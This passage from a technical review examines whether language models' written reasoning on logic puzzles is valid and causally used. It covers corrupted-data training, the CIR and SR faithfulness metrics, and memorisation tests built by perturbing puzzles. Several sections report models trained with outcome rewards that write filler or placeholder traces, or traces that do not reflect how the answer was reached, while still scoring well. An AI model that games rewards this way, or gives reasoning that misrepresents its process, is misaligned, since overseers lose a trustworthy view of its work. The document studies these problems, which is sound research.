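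### What carries over to deduction

Finding a path through a maze is a search problem. A path can be checked by following it, so it can be correct even if the search that found it was flawed. In a deductive puzzle, the answer has to be the only one the clues allow, or at least one that they entail, and the argument establishes this. The maze checker accepts only one style of search, while a logic puzzle usually has many valid derivations. The main models were also tiny and had never learned ordinary language.

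The percentages therefore don't carry over to knights and knaves, but two findings do. Accuracy and trace validity can move in opposite directions during GRPO, and a model can be almost perfectly accurate without ever writing a valid trace. A rise in accuracy on logic puzzles could fit either of the two patterns in the GRPO table.

### Wrong reasoning in the training data

Several other studies have deliberately trained models on bad reasoning, some of them with logic puzzles. Chulin Xie et al. fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on solutions to knights and knaves puzzles that had right answers but damaged reasoning. They either shuffled the steps of each solution or replaced one step with a step from a different puzzle. Accuracy on new puzzles improved even when every training example was damaged. But a single wrong step made learning slower and final accuracy lower than with clean reasoning, and shuffling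 all the steps did more harm. So the model could learn a good deal from the answers, but the content of the reasoning also mattered.

Damaging the answers had a less consistent effect. The same team trained models on answers alone, after flipping the types of one or more randomly chosen islanders in every answer. Llama3-8B still improved on new puzzles, but GPT-4o-mini, trained on five-person puzzles, did not, and it also did badly on easier ones. It improved only when no more than half of the answers were wrong.

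In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) added reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, and eight puzzle-like tasks, including Countdown, Sudoku and zebra puzzles. They first trained copies of the model with reinforcement learning and collected the copies' traces on new problems. They then fine-tuned the original model on traces that had led to either right or wrong answers, and applied reinforcement learning again.

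On most tasks the two kinds of trace had similar effects, and in some cases starting from wrong traces gave better results than reinforcement learning alone. Self Reference was the only task where the two kinds moved results in different directions. In it, the model counts the consistent ways to label seven statements about one another as true or false. This is the task most like knights and knaves, so the general finding may not apply to knights and knaves puzzles.

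Sudoku couldn't be included in the full comparison because the model never produced enough right answers to learn from. Under reinforcement learning alone, its reward stayed at 0.1, the amount given for the right layout. The team then wrote artificial traces for Sudoku, Countdown and a simpler pattern task, each with a chosen number of wrong turns that were corrected by backtracking. With five corrections per trace, the model reached 28.9% on Sudoku, compared with 14.4% with none. On Countdown, one correction worked best, with 69.7% against 38.9%. These wrong turns differ from the errors in the other studies because they are identified and abandoned within the trace, as in a proof by contradiction.

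Cai and colleagues also shuffled their best traces between problems. The answers moved with the traces, so each question came with the answer to another question. Subsequent reinforcement learning on Countdown and the pattern task earned almost no reward and stopped improving after 60 to 80 updates. A model that has learned to answer the wrong question will rarely produce a right answer to reward. This is compatible with the maze results, because every question in that experiment kept its own right answer.

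The largest study of this kind used arithmetic. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) prepared 361 versions of a set of school word problems. They planted typical mistakes, such as multiplying instead of dividing, in 10% to 100% of the solutions. The versions paired wrong reasoning with a wrong answer, wrong reasoning with the right answer, or right reasoning with a wrong answer.

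OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on each version of the data and then trained with GRPO. A test problem counted as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. After fine-tuning alone, the average score was 43.6% with clean data and 13.8% with fully corrupted data. Training on right reasoning with wrong answers lowered the score more than training on wrong reasoning with right answers. After GRPO, the model trained on clean data scored 60.7%, and even the lowest-scoring version was within two points of that.

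GRPO without fine-tuning reached only 35.0%, but fine-tuning first on eight tiny examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, was enough to raise the final score to 69.3%. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learns the form of a solution from fine-tuning and then finds the reasoning through reinforcement learning.

The researchers scored only the final answers, so the results establish that accuracy recovered after GRPO, but not that the model unlearned the planted types of mistake. The random-wall maze model would have passed the same test. Scoring the traces for those mistakes before and after GRPO would show whether the model had unlearned them.

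### Satisfiability puzzles told as stories

SATBench has the clearest figures on traces for logic puzzles, though it measures finished models, not the effect of training. Its 2,100 story puzzles average about 21 conditions each. Models answer "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", and guessing is right half the time, so a right answer alone is weak evidence of reasoning. Wei and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o judge the traces of the five best models, but only where the answer was right.

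The judge used different standards for the two labels. For a satisfiable puzzle, it extracted the trace's proposed assignment and checked it against every condition. For an unsatisfiable one, it compared the trace's explanation with a small set of conflicting conditions found by a solver. In the table, "trace" is the share of puzzles with both a right label and a correct trace, which appears to be how the paper uses its figures. "Unsupported" is the resulting share of right labels without a correct trace.

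| Model | Satisfiable: label | Trace | Unsupported | Unsatisfiable: label | Trace | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 51.9% | 33% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.0% | 46.1% | 44% | 66.4% | 61.1% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1% | 63.3% | 24% | 85.0% | 71.1% | 16% |
| o4-mini | 95.0% | 73.2% | 23% | 83.6% | 74.1% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.5% | 70.3% | 17% | 90.3% | 82.1% | 9% |

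The ranking changes when a right label counts only if the trace is also correct. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest label accuracy over both kinds of puzzle, at 89.4%, compared with 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek-R1 gave a right label with a correct trace on 76.2% of puzzles, compared with 73.7% for o4-mini.

For every model, a right label was less reliable evidence of valid reasoning on satisfiable puzzles than on unsatisfiable ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to models answering "satisfiable" without finding an assignment that works. The accuracy of weaker models fits this explanation. On the hardest puzzles, GPT-4o-mini correctly labeled 89.3% of the satisfiable ones and 13.2% of the unsatisfiable ones, close to what a model would score if it nearly always answered "satisfiable".

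The judging method may account for part of the difference. The judge had to assume that any variable the trace didn't mention was false, so an incomplete but sound explanation could fail. Human reviewers agreed with 93% of the judge's verdicts in a sample of 100 examples, and the main error they found was of this kind, where the judge extracted an assignment incompletely and rejected a sound trace. Such errors make the rates for satisfiable puzzles somewhat too high, but they probably can't explain a gap as large as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, between 44% and 8%.

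The check can also pass invalid traces. For a satisfiable puzzle, it passes any trace whose assignment works, even if the model found the assignment by luck or wrote false statements along the way.

All five models date from late 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their scores are out of date. The method is still useful because asking for an assignment or an explanation makes a yes-or-no question very hard to answer correctly by luck.

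### The missing comparison for logic puzzles

No published study seems to compare trace validity before and after training with an outcome reward alone on knights and knaves or grid puzzles. The closest evidence that validity can rise comes from the loop-free mazes and from the mathematics problems of Wen and colleagues, whose traces were judged by a small language model with 8 billion parameters.

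*VeriLogic* comes close to such a comparison. Its models decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises, and write proofs that Lean can check. The share of proofs that passed rose from 42.3% to 76.4% over successive rounds in which the model repaired its proofs using Lean's error messages. This increase reflects feedback given while the model was answering, not a change from training.

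In Chen and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six sets of logic problems in formal language rose from 90.0% to 92.7% after GRPO with rewards for the answer and the layout. In a control run that replaced those rewards with random numbers, the model still reached 91.9%. Most of the gain therefore appeared without any information about which answers were right. The remaining difference of 0.76 points is about 13 of the 1,700 test questions. On tasks where a model already does this well, a small rise in accuracy after outcome-reward training is poor evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, let alone valid deduction.

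## Testing whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A valid trace doesn't show that the model used it to reach its answer. A model that has memorized the answer to the Zoey and Oliver puzzle could write a valid derivation and then give the answer it would have given anyway. An invalid trace also doesn't show that the model lacked a sound way of reaching its answer. The small maze models, for example, found correct paths after writing traces of searches through other mazes.

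*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes that information can take from the prompt to the answer, one through the trace and one direct. A trace may contain everything needed for the answer even when the model used the direct route, so reading the trace can't show which route it was. Researchers therefore change what is in the model's context when it answers.

### Cutting the trace short

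Yu and colleagues cut the trace at different points and measure how much the answer changes. They call the result the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) and compute it as follows:

1. The model writes a trace of $T$ tokens and then an answer $y$.
2. The researchers keep only the first $k$ tokens and make the model answer at once. They record $p_k$, the probability that it now gives to $y$.
3. They repeat this for every $k$ from 1 to $T$. The last value, $p_T$, is the probability with the full trace.
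4. They measure how far each $p_k$ lies from $p_T$ and take the average.

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS stands for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, $y$ and "anything else", so the divergence takes a simple form:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,r)=H\!\left(\frac{p+r}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(r)}{2},\qquad H(x)=-x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

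The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. (Natural logarithms would make every value about 31% smaller.)

The table applies the formula to the Zoey and Oliver puzzle, with invented probabilities and only four cutting points.

| Invented case | After 1/4 of the trace | After 1/2 | After 3/4 | Full trace | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derives Zoey's type, then Oliver's | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
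| Has the answer before it starts writing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.003 |
| Writes filler, then guesses in the answer section | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Writes filler, then names a guess at the end of the trace | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

In the first row, the divergences from 0.95 are 0.42, 0.21, 0.21 and 0, which average 0.21. A model that has the correct answer before it writes its trace scores almost zero, but so does a model that guesses after finishing its trace. CIR doesn't distinguish these two models, although their accuracy over many puzzles does. The model that writes its guess into the trace scores highest, because its answer stays undetermined for longest. A high CIR therefore shows that the answer depends on the trace, but not that the trace contains a deduction.

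CIR also depends on the number of allowed answers. If a model starts at the guess rate, never favours a wrong answer and ends up certain, its CIR can't exceed 0.31 on a yes-or-no puzzle, but it can reach 0.98 on a puzzle with eight islanders. Yu and colleagues preferred tasks with more than two possible answers, which reduces the problem. Comparing CIR before and after training on one task is still safer than comparing it between tasks.

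### Passing the trace to a second model

The companion measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace contains enough information to reach the answer. A program first deletes the model's answer from the trace $t$ wherever the exact text appears, leaving $t'$. A second model then reads $t'$ twice, once with the question $q$ and once without it, and each time states the answer to which the reasoning leads. If $\hat{y}$ is the second model's answer, then

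$$\mathrm{SR}=\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(t')=\hat{y}(q,t')\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers match and as 0 if they differ.

The second model, GPT-4o-mini, was instructed to follow the trace without adding assumptions and to report finding no answer if the trace didn't lead to one. GPT-4.1-mini gave nearly the same scores, with a correlation of 0.97.

SR can catch the last case in the table, because the trace is only filler once the program has deleted the guess. But Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive. It compares only answers, so a trace can pass with steps missing. Deleting the answer by exact match also works poorly when the answer has several parts. If a trace states each islander's type in a separate sentence, the deletion may miss them all. The second model could then read the whole answer off "Zoey is a knave. Oliver is a knight.", which contains no argument.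 A low SR is therefore more informative than a high one, because it means the second model couldn't recover the answer even under a permissive test.

### Forty tasks before and after training

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from *REASONING GYM*, using GRPO with an outcome reward, 20,000 problems per run and traces of up to 1,024 tokens. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the trace made little difference to the model's answer on those tasks.

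Two of the tasks, 4×4 Sudoku (called mini_sudoku in the study) and futoshiki, are logic puzzles that people solve by elimination. In futoshiki, each row and column must contain every digit once, and inequality signs link some neighbouring cells. Both tasks ended with CIR and SR close to zero.

After training, the model wrote only one sentence in the printed Sudoku trace, restating the rules and saying that it would deduce the missing numbers, and it placed no digits in the trace. In the futoshiki trace, it wrote only that the player needs to solve the puzzle to find the numbers. Training with a related algorithm, DrGRPO, produced almost exactly the same sentences.

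At the end of training, the trace from Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on futoshiki was "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the prompt. Tian Xie et al. had to write rules against the same kind of filler in *Logic-RL*. A solver that looks for false deductions would find none in any of these traces, because they contain no deductions.

The two puzzles belong to a group of eight low-scoring tasks that Yu and colleagues studied more closely. During ordinary outcome-reward training on these tasks, accuracy rose to about 0.3 even as CIR fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 and SR fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1. For the Sudoku, the network may have learned to eliminate digits internally, or it may have memorised the 288 completed grids and learned to match the given digits to one of them. CIR and SR would be low in both cases.

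A task's final CIR and SR depended partly on their starting values, with rank correlations of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. This is plausible because GRPO can only reinforce traces that the model already writes. If the early traces are vague and the answers are sometimes right anyway, the reward doesn't train the model to write better ones.

The exception was tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, on which both CIR and SR reliably increased. On the other tasks, SR usually fell. Gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (0.57), but not clearly with gains in CIR (0.17, which could easily be chance). Perhaps the model can make such large gains on a task only by writing out useful steps. The 50-point mark isn't a sharp boundary. In a further run on the hardest problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose by only 45 points, from 0.11 to 0.56, but CIR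 rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

The paper prints one of the improved MATH traces as an example of clearer and more detailed reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le -|x|+3$. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. The trace instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). Two of these corners lie outside the region, but the triangle's area also happens to be 4.5.

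An outcome reward gives this response full marks. The response could also score well on SR, because even without the number 4.5, the trace contains the triangle's base and height, from which a second model could calculate the same area. CIR would also be high if the model got its answer from the triangle. A trace can be wrong even when the model uses it and it contains enough to reach the answer, so neither measure can replace a check of the steps.

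Results for other models were mixed. The model with 1.5 billion parameters ended most tasks with low CIR and SR. The one with 7 billion still ended some tasks with CIR near zero, but its SR generally improved. The emptiest traces may therefore occur mainly in very small models, though three sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend.

### Training the model to answer at once

If the traces contribute nothing, a model should learn just as well without them. Yu and colleagues tested this by repeating the training with all other settings unchanged, but with a prompt that told the model to answer directly and left no room for thinking.

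On the tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason scored on average 0.053 lower than the one trained to answer directly, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the tasks where at least one measure was higher, the model trained to reason scored 0.18 higher. This comparison is stronger evidence than CIR alone because it doesn't depend on how a model reacts to having its trace interrupted. On the tasks where both measures were low, accuracy after RLVR is not evidence of written deduction, since a model that writes no reasoning can do about as well.

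The control doesn't show how the network finds its answers, or that the two models find them in the same way. A model that answers "directly" may also still use several steps. It writes a Sudoku solution one digit at a time, and each digit can depend on those already written, so it can do some of the working as it writes the answer. The same is true of a list of knights and knaves.

### Solving knights and knaves without written steps

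The 40 tasks didn't include knights-and-knaves puzzles, but Chulin Xie et al. found evidence that language models can solve these without writing out their reasoning. After fine-tuning on 10,000 puzzles and their answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles. Llama3-8B, trained the same way, solved 87% of three-person puzzles, where guessing would succeed one time in eight.

The skill also carried over between puzzle sizes. In smaller runs, the team trained models on puzzles with one number of islanders and tested them on puzzles with another. Accuracy improved for most combinations, including many in which the test puzzles were larger. Memorizing puzzles couldn't produce this result. With 10,000 training puzzles, models that learned from full solutions still generally did better than those that learned from answers alone. Two-person puzzles were an exception, because the model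 trained on full solutions sometimes listed assumptions and contradictions in a loop and never reached a conclusion.

The team also applied a probe to Llama3-8B. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict a particular fact from a model's internal activity, and this one, mentioned earlier, separated true from false statements about puzzles. For puzzles with more islanders, the probe needed outputs from later layers to reach 85% accuracy. This would be expected if the network works through a puzzle in stages and larger puzzles take more stages.

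All these models learned by imitating given answers, not through reinforcement learning. The results show that a network of this size can do the hidden computation, so hidden computation is a plausible explanation for right answers with empty traces, but they don't show that RLVR leads to it on knights-and-knaves puzzles.

Probe results also need careful interpretation. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) compared how well probes predict a model's final answer with how well they predict the next name the model will write. They tested Qwen3.5-4B on several tasks, including puzzles that ask for the order of five or seven objects. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 70.5% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right 16.6% of the time, which is about chance.

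So a probe that appears to detect a decision may only detect the next word. A different model and probe gave the opposite result on general-knowledge questions, so the pattern isn't universal. The next-word finding doesn't refute the result from the probe for true and false statements, which had a different target. But like any probe, that one shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it to choose an answer.

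### What an early answer leaves open

If a model gives the same answer with and without most of its trace, it may have guessed, recalled the answer or computed it internally. Accuracy on new puzzles helps distinguish these explanations. A model that settles on its answers early and is right half the time might be guessing at random on yes-or-no puzzles, but it can't be on eight-person puzzles, which have many possible answers.

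A low CIR shows that the model didn't need the trace, but the model may still have relied on it. Similarly, a person who can solve a small puzzle mentally may still write out the steps and read the answer from the page, yet would give the same answer if the page were taken away.

Altering the trace can test whether the answer depends on it. If a false step changes the answer, the model must have been using the trace. However, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found a problem with this test in experiments on school mathematics with two small Qwen2.5 models. Given a finished solution, the models tended to copy the stated answer instead of following the steps again. A false step in the middle may then have no effect because the right answer still appears at the end.

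The same models did depend on the steps while writing their own solutions. When the researchers gave them a correct solution one step at a time, the models rarely answered correctly after seeing only the first step. An experiment that alters a trace therefore also has to remove or change any answer it contains.

### Larger models and harder puzzles

Most of the models above are small, and there seem to be no CIR results for large reasoning models trained on logic puzzles. In the closest test, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) took three models with 14 to 26 billion parameters and cut their reasoning traces after each sentence. The problems included *ZebraLogic* grid puzzles as well as mathematics and science questions.

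In most traces, the model's confidence in its answer jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. Scalena and colleagues call this sentence the commitment boundary. Across the four sets of problems, Gemma-4-26B typically reached it after 13% to 23% of its trace and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Much of the remaining text was rechecking that had almost no effect on the answer.

They also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they gave it only the part up to the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers there, it kept its answer in 61% of runs. The early part of the trace therefore contributed to the answer on these problems.

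Two features of the study limit what it can show about puzzles. The researchers dropped every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, so the study can't measure how often a trace is unnecessary from the start. They also measured confidence by the first token of the answer, so in a grid puzzle with a long answer, measured confidence could jump when the model has worked out only the first entry.

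One result suggests that models may need more of the trace on grid puzzles. Researchers trained a probe on mathematics traces to detect the boundary and used it to stop gpt-oss-20b there. On *ZebraLogic*, this saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. The probe may have stopped some traces too early because it had not been trained on puzzles, but the figures are not evidence that the model had settled most of its answers long before the end.

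Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, ran a test closer to SR on *ZebraLogic*. They gave weaker models each puzzle with increasingly long parts of a trace written by Qwen3-4B or gpt-oss-20b. With complete traces, the weaker models' accuracy came within about 4 percentage points of that of the models that wrote them, although one of the weaker models solved only 8% of the puzzles on its own. These traces therefore contained far more usable information than the one-sentence Sudoku traces.

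But much of that information was the answer itself. When the weaker models had to answer at once, their accuracy stayed low until late in the trace. By the time they first got a puzzle right, an average of 82.8% of the solution's entries had already appeared in the text, compared with 37.7% when they could continue reasoning. The models that had to answer at once might have done just as well with a trace that listed the entries without justifying them. The experiment also can't show whether the original model relied on its own trace.

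A model seems to depend less on its reasoning trace when it can answer the question without one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as it worked on multiple-choice questions. On general-knowledge questions, it could often give its final answer from the start. On graduate-level science questions, its early answers were close to chance and improved as the trace went on. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the much smaller Qwen3-4B changed its answer during only 32% of its traces, on a mix of tasks that included no logic puzzles.

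The clearest case of dependence comes from a task that is hard for networks to do internally, which is deciding whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on this and 11 other kinds of task. Without written reasoning, the model did little better than chance on the digit task. With it, the accuracy of a probe for the final answer stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose to 97%. GRPO can therefore produce a model that depends on its written steps, at least when it has no easier way to get the answer.

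Logic puzzles probably lie between these extremes. On the ordering puzzles used by Han and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B was right 58% of the time when it answered directly and 85% when it reasoned first, where chance was about 17%. The model didn't need a trace for many of its right answers, but it did need one for at least a quarter of the puzzles. An overall score mixes these two kinds of puzzle, so a truncation test is most informative on puzzles the model gets wrong when it answers directly.

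## Altering training puzzles to separate memory from deduction

A model that gives the right answer with almost none of its trace may have computed the answer internally or remembered it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) faced this ambiguity in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, which tested models on school mathematics. With no trace, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about a fifth of the problems in English, French and Chinese. The team found signs of partial memorisation but concluded that hidden computation also contributed. Changing a puzzle's clues so that they require a different answer can help to separate the two explanations, because the remembered answer is then wrong.

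The method works best on generated training puzzles, because researchers know exactly which ones the model was trained on. For famous puzzles from the web, they usually have to guess whether the training data included them.

### How to alter a puzzle

Chulin Xie et al. require that a perturbed puzzle look almost the same as the original, need the same kind of reasoning at about the same difficulty, and have exactly one solution, which must differ from the original one.

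Their program changes a puzzle's logic in two ways. A statement perturbation replaces everything one islander says, while a leaf perturbation changes a single basic claim inside a statement. After each change, a solver recomputes the answer, and the program discards the new puzzle if it has no solution, several solutions or the old solution. It tries up to 2,000 times per puzzle.

In one of their examples, Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave," and Jacob says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight." If Jacob is a knight, his remark is true and the two are the same type. If Jacob is a knave, his remark is false and they are different types. Oliver is a knight in both cases, so his statement is true and Jacob is a knave. If "knave" in Oliver's statement is changed to "knight," most of the derivation still works, but Jacob is now a knight and the old answer is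 wrong.

*Logic-RL* varies the Zoey and Oliver puzzle by replacing a whole statement. Zoey now says, "Oliver is a knight or Zoey is a knight." Oliver's statement is unchanged and still makes Zoey a knave whatever Oliver is. Her new statement must therefore be false, and an "or" statement is false only when both parts are false, so Oliver is a knave too. A model that repeats the memorized answer, "Zoey is a knave, Oliver is a knight," gets Oliver wrong.

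Small puzzles don't always allow a suitable leaf perturbation. The program found one for only 76% of the two-person training puzzles, compared with 93.4% of the three-person puzzles and all of the seven- and eight-person puzzles. A test on two-person puzzles therefore leaves out about a quarter of them, and the rest may not be typical of two-person puzzles in general.

Keeping the difficulty constant is harder than keeping the solution unique. Zoey's original remark made one claim and the new one makes two, so the altered puzzle may be slightly harder. One way to check is to give the original and altered sets to a model that has seen neither. If it does worse on the altered set, some of the trained model's failures on that set are probably due to difficulty.

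### Changing only the wording

A model might fail an altered puzzle because any unfamiliar text confuses it. A second set of changes tests for this by leaving the logic alone. Chulin Xie et al. replace the islanders' names with uncommon ones such as Zephyr and Elowen, rename the roles (for instance, to saints and sinners), or put the statements in a different order. None of these changes who tells the truth, so a model that recognises the puzzle can still use its remembered answer. Comparing the results of the two kinds of change over many puzzles helps to explain the failures:

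| After a logical change | After a wording change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | Mostly right | The model works out the answer, in its trace or internally |
| Mostly wrong | Mostly right | The model recognises the puzzle and recalls its answer |
| Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | The model's memory depends on the exact text, or the model is unreliable in general |
| Mostly right | Mostly wrong | The new wording causes trouble that has little to do with memory |

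The sixth perturbation swaps the two roles, so that knaves tell the truth and knights lie. The logic stays the same, but every label in the correct answer changes. Zoey's remark from the original puzzle becomes "Oliver is not a knave" and Oliver's becomes "Oliver is a knave if and only if Zoey is a knight." Zoey is still the liar, so the correct answer is now that Zoey is a knight and Oliver is a knave.

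A model can fail the changed puzzle by repeating the old answer, which gets both labels wrong. It can also fail without recalling that answer, if it overlooks the new definition of "knight" and reasons correctly from the usual one. Zoey's remark would then put both islanders in the same group, which would make Oliver's statement false and both of them knaves.

### The memorisation score and its noise floor

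Chulin Xie et al. combine accuracy and consistency in one number, the memorisation score, which they call LiMem. The consistency ratio is the share of the originally solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. The score is

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency ratio})$$

The score equals the share of all puzzles that the model solves as given but fails after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after one statement in each changes, the consistency ratio is 54/90, or 0.6, and the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36.

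A low score can also come from a model that solves almost nothing, so it is good news only when accuracy is high.

Even a model without any memory of the puzzles gets a score above zero if it sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it reasons about every puzzle from scratch but slips on 10% of them, with slips on the original and altered versions independent of each other. It solves 90% of the originals and fails 10% of their altered versions, for a score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With accuracy $a$ on both versions, this noise floor is

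$$a(1-a)$$

The floor is highest at 50% accuracy, where it reaches 0.25. If both versions are equally hard, independent slips can't produce a higher score, apart from sampling error. In the example with 90 solved puzzles, they would account for about 0.09 of the 0.36.

Harder alterations raise the score even without memorisation. If the model solves 90% of the originals but only 70% of the altered puzzles, independent errors alone give a score of 0.27. A small sample adds uncertainty. With 100 puzzles, a measured score of 0.36 has a margin of error of about ±0.09.

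A better control is to calculate the same score on puzzles the model can't have memorised. Chulin Xie et al. did this with their test set. On five- and eight-person puzzles, the models were generally more consistent on test puzzles than on training puzzles, as expected if they had memorised some training puzzles. On three-person puzzles, consistency was about the same on both sets, so many of the failures there probably had little to do with memorising particular puzzles.

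The score can also understate memorisation. Suppose a model recalls the answers to every two-person training puzzle and guesses whenever a puzzle has changed. A quarter of its guesses are right, so it scores 0.75 instead of 1. A model that answers every original from memory but can work out the altered puzzles scores close to 0.

A low score also doesn't show that the model writes valid derivations. A model can solve both the original and the altered puzzle by eliminating some possibilities and stopping at the first assignment that fits, or by working out the answer internally and writing an empty trace.

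### What fine-tuned models remembered

Chulin Xie et al. first applied the test to models trained by supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show what RLVR does. They generated 1,000 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles for each size from three to eight people, with fewer training puzzles for two people. They also made altered versions of the puzzles. They trained separate copies of Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on each size, some on answers alone and others on full solutions.

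On eight-person training puzzles, memorisation scores reached about 0.5 under various perturbations. Independent slips on equally hard puzzles could produce at most half that score, so this is good evidence of memorisation. Scores were higher on five- and eight-person puzzles than on three-person ones, and GPT-4o-mini generally scored lower than Llama3-8B.

Changing a puzzle's logic produced higher scores than changing its wording. The models could often recognise a puzzle with new names or reordered statements, but failed when its answer changed. For Llama3-8B, combining a leaf perturbation with reordering the statements produced a higher score than changing the wording alone.

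Swapping the roles had the largest effect. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose to about 0.8. Chulin Xie et al. suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and ignore the new definition. They consider the swap somewhat adversarial and base their main analysis on the other changes. That choice seems right, because a score of 0.8 here could come largely from misreading the rules.

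Training GPT-4o-mini on full solutions, each with a valid derivation of the answer, didn't reliably prevent it from memorising answers. Its memorisation scores were not consistently lower than after training on answers alone.

As training continued, the memorisation score rose, but the share of solved puzzles that failed after a change fell. Both can happen because the score also depends on accuracy. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 95% while that share drops from 70% to 50%, the score rises from 0.28 to 0.48, even though the model has become more consistent. A rising score therefore doesn't show that memory is replacing reasoning.

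The transfer between puzzle sizes supports this. The gains were largest on puzzles with up to six people, and GPT-4o-mini reached about 90% on new four- and five-person puzzles after training on 10,000 eight-person ones. But no model became perfect on new puzzles, and Chulin Xie et al. say the models may have learned shortcut rules that solve only some kinds of puzzle.

### Predicting which puzzles a model recalls

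If models recall some answers and work out others, it would be useful to know which are which without altering every puzzle. Chulin Xie et al. labelled each training puzzle that a model had solved by whether the model still solved it after it was altered. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label on 80% of these puzzles and tested them on the rest.

They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen puzzle from one group above a randomly chosen puzzle from the other. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The table shows the best results for three-person puzzles with leaf perturbations. "Text" includes the puzzle, its worked solution and the model's response.

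| Model and training | Information used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, answers only | Text | 0.627 |
| GPT-4o-mini, answers only | Text | 0.629 |
| Llama3-8B, answers only | Internal activity | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini, full solutions | Text | 0.787 |

These classifiers do better than chance, but they are too weak to sort individual answers reliably. This may be partly because some labels are wrong. If a model reasons correctly about the original puzzle but makes a mistake on the altered version, its original answer is wrongly labelled as memorised. No classifier could predict these mistakes if they were random.

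The classifiers may also detect difficulty instead of memory. Text length was a useful predictor, and longer puzzles or solutions may offer more chances for mistakes. The results based on the network's internal activity are slightly more informative. The classifiers predicted better with activity from the fine-tuned model than with activity from the same model before training, so the difference between the two kinds of puzzle seems to have come partly from the fine-tuning.

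### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning in Logic-RL

Tian Xie et al. used the memorisation score to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. For fine-tuning, they sampled responses from the original model, kept those with right answers and trained on the shortest ones. They then altered the training puzzles by changing one islander's statement or reordering the statements. For each method, they plotted accuracy on new puzzles against the memorisation score during training.

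Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised the memorisation score quickly but improved test accuracy only slightly. Reinforcement learning (RL) reached higher test accuracy, while its memorisation score rose very little or fell. The paper sums this up as "SFT memorizes; RL generalizes". It shows the comparison only in a graph.

If the model learned to solve the puzzles without memorising them, the change in the score should be small or negative. The table shows the noise floor at each training size, calculated from the accuracies in *Logic-RL* on the assumption that the model was equally accurate on the original and altered training puzzles.

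| Islanders | Accuracy before | Noise floor before | Accuracy after | Noise floor after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 0.12 | | 0.08 |

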